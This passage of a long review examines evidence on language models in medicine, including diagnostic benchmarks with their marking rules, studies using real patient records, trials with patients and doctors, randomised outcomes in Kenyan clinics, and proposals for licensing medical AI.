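A related experiment used percentages instead of ratings. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave o1-preview five primary care cases and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. In an earlier study, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had been asked the same questions. The reference ranges came from published research. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, except on a stress test for heart disease,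 where its estimates were closer to the reference range than those of GPT-4 or the clinicians. Five cases are too few to be conclusive, but o1-preview showed no sign of being worse than clinicians at these estimates. This makes it more plausible that its low concordance score came partly from how it used the rating scale.

### A single diagnosis or the whole list

Before settling on a diagnosis, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain what they have seen so far. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested this step separately. They presented 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, in stages to 21 models, ranging from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. At each stage the models answered questions about the differential diagnosis, the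 tests to order, the final diagnosis or the treatment. Each model went through the full set three times, giving 16,254 responses.

HealthDay (2026) reports that, by the strictest measure, every model failed more than 80% of the questions on differential diagnosis but fewer than 40% of those on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and refine them.

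Much of the contrast comes from the marking. Models had to select every option that applied, and a response failed if it missed a correct option or included a wrong one. Small errors add up under this rule, as with the altered Polish exam questions. If a question lists eight conditions, a model that judges each one correctly 82% of the time will get all eight right only about 20% of the time. A question about the final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake.

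The paper's own figures show that the models' lists were much better than the failure rates suggest. Its main measure, the PrIME-LLM score, plots a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon and reports how much of the full pentagon the resulting shape covers. If the five accuracies are a, b, c, d and e, in order around the chart, the geometry reduces to

PrIME-LLM score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

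Grok 4 scored 0.78. If its accuracy on differential diagnosis had been only 0.20, even perfect marks in the other four areas would have given it (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 5 = 0.68. The accuracies in the chart must therefore come from a more lenient measure than the failure rates, most likely one that gives partial credit. Differential diagnosis was still the weakest area on that measure, but a regression across all the models puts it only about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, at most half the gap under all-or-nothing marking.

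(The formula also explains why PrIME-LLM scores spread the models further apart than plain accuracy does. Multiplying pairs of accuracies is much like squaring them, so a range of 0.81 to 0.90 becomes roughly 0.66 to 0.81. The published scores run from 0.64 to 0.78, and they rank the models almost exactly as plain accuracy does.)

The remaining 21 points could be a real weakness, but this experiment can't show that models settle too early. A model fails a question if it either omits a condition or adds an extra one, and the failure rates don't separate the two. Experts might also disagree about the answer key. When the man with painful urination first arrives, one doctor might list a kidney stone and another might not. No doctors took the test, so nobody knows how often they would have failed it.

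Other choices probably lowered the scores. Rao and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning settings wherever they could, although the models specialised in reasoning did better as a group. One medical student marked each response. However, the cases are public, which could have raised the scores if the models had seen them in training. The result is a good reason not to let these models draw up a complete list without supervision, but it is poor evidence that they reason worse than doctors.

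### Real patients with abdominal pain

All the cases so far were written for teaching or testing. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Hager and colleagues used the hospital records of 2,400 real patients who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The model started with the patient's history and could request a physical examination, laboratory tests and scans before giving a diagnosis and treatment plan.

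Even when the models received all the information at once, the best one correctly diagnosed about 73% of a sample of patients, while doctors averaged about 89%. When the models had to gather the information themselves, they often failed to request the examinations and tests that clinical guidelines call for. They also misjudged whether laboratory values were high or low even when given the normal range, and their diagnoses could change when the same facts came in a different order.

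An exam question would rarely expose these basic failures, since a vignette presents the relevant results in a sensible order. But the models tested were from an early generation. The rules for using the records prohibited sending them to commercial services, so Hager's team could test only open models built on Llama 2, which had long since fallen behind the leading models on MedQA as well. The study's method is still useful, and its results show how much clinical ability a model can lack while doing tolerably well on exams, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

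### A reasoning model in the emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues tested a stronger model on real records. They randomly chose 80 patients who had come to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and then been admitted to a general ward or intensive care. They were able to retrieve records for 79 of them.

OpenAI's o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each read the text of every patient's record as it stood at three moments, and each time listed up to five possible diagnoses. At triage, the record held little more than the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, with a nurse's note. After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also held the history, the physical examination, laboratory results and reports on any scans. The third version added the notes from admission. Two other physicians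 had already read the entire record, including later visits, and worked out what each patient had.

Those two physicians then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. To hide the source, the researchers reduced every response to a plain ranked list in the same style. For about 84% of the lists, the graders said they couldn't tell whether the author was a person or a model. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

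| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The final paper appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026 and covers 76 patients. At triage, o1 was right for 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). That is nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. The gap narrowed as more information came in, and the blogger allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that it was no longer statistically significant by admission.

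This is strong evidence that the ability behind a high exam score can carry over to real records. Nobody had tidied the notes into a vignette, o1 had no answer options to choose from, and it is very unlikely to have seen the records before because they were private. The physicians worked from the same text. By late 2026 standards, o1 is also an old model.

This result is compatible with the high failure rates on differential diagnosis in Rao's study because the two teams used nearly opposite marking rules. Brodeur's graders passed a list if it included the right disease anywhere, however many wrong ones it also contained. Rao's team failed the whole response for a single wrong entry. A model that tends to list many diseases will do well under the first rule and badly under the second. The first rule also favours whoever uses all five places, since a doctor who wrote down only three diagnoses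 had fewer chances to be right.

The better rule depends on what the list is for. As a second opinion, a long list helps if it reminds a doctor of something she missed, and she can cross out the rest. If an agent ordered tests for everything on its own list, each wrong entry would cost money and might harm the patient.

The script concordance results are harder to reconcile with Brodeur's study because both projects tested o1-preview, and McCoy is an author of both papers. o1-preview did badly at rating single findings but was very good at naming diseases in Brodeur's other experiments. The most likely explanation is that these are partly separate skills. A model can overrate several minor findings and still list the right disease, as long as the important findings also point to it.

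### What the emergency study leaves out

Before o1 saw a case, a triage nurse had chosen what to write down. The later notes included the treating doctors' reasoning, and the admission notes contained the team's assessment and plan. The two physicians had the same notes, so the comparison is fair, but the scores don't measure how well o1 or the physicians would assess a patient without them. The physicians were also specialists in internal medicine, while the doctors who normally make these decisions are trained in emergency medicine.

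Every patient was ill enough to be admitted, so this study, like Microsoft's original one, couldn't measure false alarms in healthier people. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency doctors focus less on the exact diagnosis than on deciding who needs care first, what to do immediately and whom to admit.

Independent experts made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, because o1 had only offered second opinions on text. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that nobody had analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its mistakes fell mostly on older people or those who speak little English, the average score would not show it.

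### The other experiments in the same paper

The remaining experiments used written cases and o1-preview. On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78.3% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 52% of the time. Graders judged its choice of next test correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. Its list included the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases published after its training data ended, compared with 79.8% of earlier ones. This difference could easily be chance, so memorised cases probably don't explain much of its success.

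The largest gap between o1-preview and physicians was in treatment decisions. On five cases marked against an expert-written scoring guide, o1-preview had a median score of 86%, while physicians with access to ordinary reference sources had a median of 34%. Treatment questions like these often have several defensible answers, so the result is some evidence against the objection that models are good only at naming diseases. But there were only five cases, and the physicians' scores came from an earlier study.

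The blogger allenlimd goes too far in arguing that this use of older results inflates the model's lead because the physicians in five of the paper's six experiments had answered different cases and had different graders. In the treatment experiment, the physicians had answered the same five cases as the model, and Brodeur and colleagues used the same scoring guide. Different people applied the guide, and a more generous grader could account for some of the gap, but hardly for 50 points.

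In another experiment, graders rated how well o1-preview and attending physicians explained their reasoning at four stages of 20 teaching cases. o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for the physicians. These ratings measure the quality of written explanations, and a doctor who wrote tersely may have reasoned just as well. A more practical check on the same cases was whether the first list of possible diagnoses included those that would be dangerous to miss. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians.

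The preprint overstated its results by describing o1-preview's performance as superhuman in every experiment. The model had no statistically significant lead over physicians on the dangerous diagnoses or on six diagnostic cases that had never been public, although its median score on those six cases was 97% and the median for physicians using ordinary references was 74%. The title of the version in *Science* omits the word "superhuman".

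### The rest of the work with records

Diagnosis is a small part of what hospitals want from a language model. MedHELM, a set of tests that a Stanford-led team released in 2025, began with a list of 121 tasks that clinicians do or would hand over, such as writing up a visit, explaining a treatment to a patient, or checking whether someone qualifies for a clinical trial. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed the list. The team then gathered 35 benchmarks to represent the list's main areas, so MedHELM doesn't test every task separately.

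The nine models in the first round included DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on writing clinical notes and between 0.78 and 0.83 on communicating with patients. They scored lower on supporting clinical decisions (0.56–0.72) and lowest on administration and workflow (0.53–0.63). Part of this pattern may come from the marking. A panel of language models rated much of the written work, so a fluent but mediocre summary can earn a decent rating. Many of the other tasks had a single right answer, so a mistake such as a wrong billing code earns nothing.

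The low scores on administration are still striking, because these tasks require little medical knowledge, only careful reading of a long document and exact adherence to local rules. This fits Kim and Yoon's finding that MedQA scores were only slightly better than chance at predicting how well models extract information from text.

BRIDGE extends the same kind of testing to 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. In its first round of results, which covered 52 models, some open models did about as well as the leading commercial ones, which is relevant to hospitals that can't send records to an outside company. Models with extra medical training often did worse than newer general models, just as general models overtook medical ones on MedQA. Neither MedHELM nor BRIDGE ranks models against doctors doing the same tasks, so a low score may reflect a hard task as much as a weak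 model.

### Acting inside the records system

In all of these tests, the model only reads and writes text. An agent in a hospital might also change the record, for example by entering a blood pressure, ordering a drug or referring a patient to a specialist. To test this, researchers at Stanford built MedAgentBench, a working imitation of a records system with 100 patient profiles and more than 700,000 pieces of data. Physicians wrote 300 tasks for it.

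The agent gets an instruction in plain language and has to send the system correctly formatted requests. In one kind of task, it checks a patient's latest magnesium level and, if the level is low, orders a replacement dose according to written rules. The agent must find the right patient, pick out the most recent result, compare it with the threshold, work out the dose and place the order. A medical student would know enough medicine to do this, but a mistake at any step makes the result wrong.

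In the original 2025 study, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 70% of the tasks, including 85% of those that only required looking something up and 54% of those that required changing the record. No doctors took the test for comparison. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that the 70% figure doesn't show how well a current one would do. The difference between looking things up and changing the record is more likely to remain important, because a clinician can check a wrong answer before using it, while a wrong order may be on its way to the pharmacy before anyone checks it.

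## What happens when patients and doctors use these models?

When a model reads a hospital record, a doctor decides what to do with its answer, but patients who use a chatbot at home make that decision themselves. Trials with users therefore measure a person and a model together, and the pair often does much worse than the model alone. In a University of Oxford trial, language models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when researchers gave them the whole case. Members of the public who used the same models named one in at most about a third of cases.

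A gap like this can have three causes. The model may lack ability and give poor advice even when it has all the facts. Communication may fail because the user leaves out something important or doesn't follow good advice. Or the setting may keep good advice from helping, for example when it arrives after the doctor has explained the treatment, or when nearly all the patients would have recovered anyway. MedQA gives evidence only about the model's ability.

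### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having a health problem at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they all agreed on the right level of care, choosing from self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

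The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone had to choose a level of care and name the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and both questions directly to the models.

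| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Under about 48% | No significant difference from people using models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which gives the table's rough upper limit of 48%. Access to a model made people worse at identifying what might be wrong and no better at deciding where to go for care. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

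The models' own errors explain almost none of the gap in naming conditions, but they explain more of the poor choices about care, since the models alone chose the right care only 56.3% of the time on average.

### Where the conversations failed

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations, or about 69% on average. This lets us divide the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% or less:

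relevant condition never came up: 94.9 − 68.6 ≈ 26 points

it came up, but the user didn't give it as an answer: 68.6 − 34.5 ≈ 34 points or more

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Users later added symptoms in only seven of those 16. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. A doctor taking a history would ask about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

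Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The advice is partly at fault, because a list of possible conditions leaves users to make the choice they needed help with.

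The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended that someone in Britain call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Twice, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

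The scoring probably exaggerates the gap a little. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, so a longer list had a better chance, and a model asked to name all the relevant conditions is likely to list more than 1.33. But this can't account for a fall of 60 points, and it affects the comparison between people using models and the control group much less.

### Did MedQA scores predict the result?

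Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's MedQA score with the success rate of the people who had used it. The model's score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

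The gap between exam scores and users' results is strong evidence that a high exam score is a poor predictor of how well people will do with a model's help. The lack of correlation between the two is weaker evidence, because the individual MedQA scores were imprecise, with only ten questions about subarachnoid haemorrhage and six about tinnitus (ringing in the ears). By the usual formula, a score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The comparison is also mainly between conditions and includes only three models, so it doesn't contradict Kim and Yoon's finding that models with higher MedQA scores tend to do better on written clinical tasks.

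Simulated users were also a poor substitute for people. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the human results. Its choices of care were also far too consistent, with all ten attempts right or all ten wrong in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Simulated users did not name the condition more often in the scenarios where people did. Simulated consultations like those in AgentClinic can test whether a model asks good questions, but these results are a reason not to use them to predict how well the public will do with the model.

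The participants had no symptoms. Someone who is ill knows more about their pain than a scenario can describe and has more reason to persist than a volunteer paid £2.25, but may also be frightened or confused. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024 and leave open whether improvements in newer models would benefit their users. A model that interviewed people more carefully could recover some of the missing facts.

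### AMIE with real patients

Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by typed chat, had outscored primary care doctors in consultations with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. AMIE used a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts to choose each question. It summarised the patient's account so that the patient could correct it, then presented some possible diagnoses. The clinician received the conversation before the appointment.

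A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. Three times the supervising doctor added something, once to correct AMIE when it had treated a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks after the visits, three internal medicine specialists reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnoses. Among the 98 patients who completed both steps, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis for 90%, and its top diagnosis was correct for 56%.

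Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and order tests, while AMIE had only the chat. Most of the clinicians could also read AMIE's list first, which would tend to make the two sets of diagnoses more alike. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference answer was a clinician's judgement. AMIE's accuracy remained high among the 46 patients who had a confirming test.

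Most patients gave the model enough information when it led the interview, which counts against the idea that ordinary people can't. The results don't show how much of the difference from the Oxford study came from the interview, because AMIE also used newer models and the patients had real symptoms. The study also selected people who were likely to manage well. Participants had to speak English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two people had to leave the study when the conversation revealed that their real concern was an excluded one that their booking hadn't mentioned.

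Every patient went on to see a clinician, so the study didn't test whether people would choose the right care based on AMIE's advice. It also had no control group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's health. The intended benefit to clinicians depended on the clinic's routine giving them a chance to read the conversation or its summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they hadn't had that chance.

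### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI released ChatGPT Health to the public in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026) asked it how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. They ran each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

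Those 64 responses came from only four cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test on stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health didn't underestimate the urgency in any of 128 responses. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of emergencies it would miss in use, but the asthma error was consistent. In one response, ChatGPT Health identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. No user had withheld information, so this looks like a failure of the model's judgement.

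ChatGPT Health also showed its crisis-line banner unpredictably. For a man who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and in none of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. A multiple-choice exam wouldn't reveal this kind of fault.

The test was much like an exam, because the prompt made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same cases to six other models in several formats (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026). On the four emergency cases, the models' error rate depended heavily on the format.

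| How the case was written | How the model had to answer | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four letters | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | In its own words | 50% |

All the errors behind the 50% figure were advice to be seen the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of the free-text answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a home reading or another symptom was present, and in a real conversation the patient could have replied. In a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely.

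Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that the format caused its errors. ChatGPT Health made one error on the plain versions of the four emergency cases, which left out the added details about race, family and so on.

Newer general models seem to underestimate urgency less often, but still often enough to matter. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of four of 50 high-risk breathing problems, compared with eight for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These cases differ from those used to test ChatGPT Health, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

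### Doctors with a chatbot

Doctors should be better than the public at giving a model the right facts and judging its advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training. A randomly chosen half had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

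The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional sources. After statistical adjustment, the difference was two points, with an interval from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, about 16 points better than the doctors without it (interval 2 to 30).

Some of GPT-4's lead may come from the marking, since a model can list findings for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor under time pressure may leave out the obvious ones. The researchers had also refined their prompt in advance, whereas 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a model once or never. Even so, the doctors with GPT-4 made little use of a tool that could have raised their scores, so the trial points more to poor communication between doctors and model than to a lack of ability in the model. The doctors may have written poor prompts,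 stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of the research, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh's team asked 92 doctors what they would do next in five cases, such as which treatment to start. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored better than those without it, by about 6.5 points, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. These decisions often involve several considerations, and doctors may find it easier to add one that the model suggests than to reconsider a diagnosis they have already made.

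How doctors and models work together may also matter. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with doctors. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where their analyses agreed and differed. Doctors who worked this way did better than doctors using conventional sources. This is some evidence that a better-designed collaboration can provide a benefit that access to a chatbot alone did not, although the two trials also differed in other ways.

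It is less clear whether practice with the tool helps. In Goh's first trial, doctors who used chatbots more than once a month scored five points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but the confidence interval ran from seven points lower to 16 higher. All three trials used GPT-4, so newer models can't explain why the later results were better. The trials also don't show how much doctors would gain from the models of late 2026.

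### Better notes or better care?

In a clinic, a doctor may not have time to consult a chatbot. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, had this problem with the first version of its tool, AI Consult. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct suggestions. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. GPT-4o now checks the record as the clinician fills it in and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

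Penda had considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. This problem comes from the setting in which the model is used, since the same advice could have helped a few minutes earlier.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. Independent doctors reviewed the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits in the AI group had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% in the other group, and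 that about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper, and OpenAI selected the doctors who reviewed the notes.

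The reviewers never saw the patients, which is a more basic problem. AI Consult alerts clinicians when something is missing from the record, so it could improve their notes more than the care they give.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to address this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after reading a language model's feedback. A doctor then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which one the model had influenced. The team also tested patients for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia when their symptoms and age or sex made the tests relevant.

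The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the model's advice led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that were negative. The advice didn't significantly increase the number of cases they found.

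This study also comes closest to separating the causes. The model averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient. Following a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers accepted about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. So the model often gave unhelpful advice, and health workers did little to filter it out.

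Missing information was a smaller part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Doctors' plans can also be wrong, but the laboratory results showed no sign of a large benefit either. The study couldn't measure patients' recovery, because the doctors treated everyone.

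### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured recovery in a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025 and followed the officers' patients for 14 days. Experts decided which patients had treatment failure.

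Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI Consult while the adjusted odds were lower, partly because the balance between the groups varied by clinic. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. If patients there were more likely to get worse for other reasons, the raw figures would make the tool look less effective than it was.

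The trial therefore neither proved nor ruled out a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. They call any benefit probably modest, which is fair in absolute terms, but five fewer would be a large share of the roughly 20 failures per 1,000 in the trial. The trial was much too small to detect an effect as small as the 6% lower odds of death associated with a higher licensing score among American doctors.

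Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI Consult, judging their diagnoses and treatment plans more appropriate. But the groups didn't differ clearly in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but the results fit the Nigerian finding that better notes are weak evidence of better treatment.

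The problem seems to have been less the model's advice than the clinical officers' failure to follow it fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. The review can't show how many patients would have recovered sooner if the officers had followed it.

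The setting also limited how much benefit the trial could measure. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement on that measure. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, and officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned. Some benefits also take longer than fourteen days to appear. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a child's heart defect she would normally have missed. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. If she had sent the child home, the harm might not have appeared for months, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success.

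The researchers found no harm caused by AI Consult, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms. There were 17 deaths or hospitalisations in the control group and 14 in the AI group. After the first results, simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare.

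## What should an exam score count for when medical AI is approved?

A trial like the one in Nairobi takes months and thousands of patients, while a company can run an exam benchmark in a day. Companies that sell medical AI therefore have an incentive to advertise exam scores. American regulators have so far asked for evidence other than exam scores, though not always before patients start using the product.

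### One company's 97.5%

Vera Health sells a tool that searches the medical literature and answers doctors' questions. The company's *Comprehensive Performance Evaluation of Vera* (2025) reports that the tool scored 97.5% on the USMLE, including 96.7% on Step 3. The tool answered a sample of multiple-choice questions from official preparation materials rather than taking the actual exam, so the Step 3 score leaves out the case simulations.

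Vera Health claims a lead of 3.5 points over the next best system, but it doesn't say how many questions it used or whether its rivals answered the same ones. The margin of error for a score of 97.5% would be about 2.2 points either way with 200 questions, and about one point with 1,000. The company also attributes its lead over general models to its medical specialisation, but the general model it names is GPT-4o, at 90%, and o1-preview had reached 96.0% on MedQA the year before.

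The same tool scored 84.9% on 655 specialist questions first published in *NEJM AI*, and 62.2% on 500 questions from MedXpertQA, a harder set. On MedXpertQA, it got 59.3% of the diagnosis questions right and 51.5% of the 68 questions on the heart and circulation. A doctor who saw only the 97.5% score could easily expect far too much of the tool's answers about a difficult heart patient.

The 97.5% score is reasonable evidence that the tool has broad knowledge of textbook medicine. Vera Health tested the product with its standard prompt, as customers use it, which is more informative than a score for the underlying model. But the test didn't involve doctors, so it can't show whether they would ask the tool good questions, notice its mistakes or treat patients better. Vera Health concedes that benchmark scores don't guarantee clinical effectiveness, but still concludes that its results support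 use at the point of care. Supporting that conclusion would require at least an independent comparison with general models and a trial with users.

### Licensing software like a practitioner

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025). Device review suits a program that only classifies spots on lung scans, but it is a poor fit for a language model that can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and advise a patient, especially when one company built the model, another fine-tuned it and a third added plug-ins.

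Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarizes a proposal by Bressman and colleagues to license medical AI systems much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. A system would first pass "AI national board examinations" in specific competencies, then work under supervision at accredited health systems, in a kind of residency. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could set tighter limits or switch the system off. Every year the developer would rerun updated benchmarks and report clinical results to a board, which could demand a fix or suspend or revoke the licence.

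The main advantage is that a model could be permitted to do more as the evidence for it grows. A hospital might let a model draft replies to patients this year and adjust blood pressure drugs next year, without treating the two as separate products. The exam would also have roughly the same role as the USMLE has for doctors.

One objection is that existing exams were built for people, who also train with patients. The proposal partly meets this by calling for separate AI exams and supervised practice. If a board used the USMLE or MedQA instead, nearly every leading model would pass, and the board would have to rely entirely on supervised practice to find the unsafe ones.

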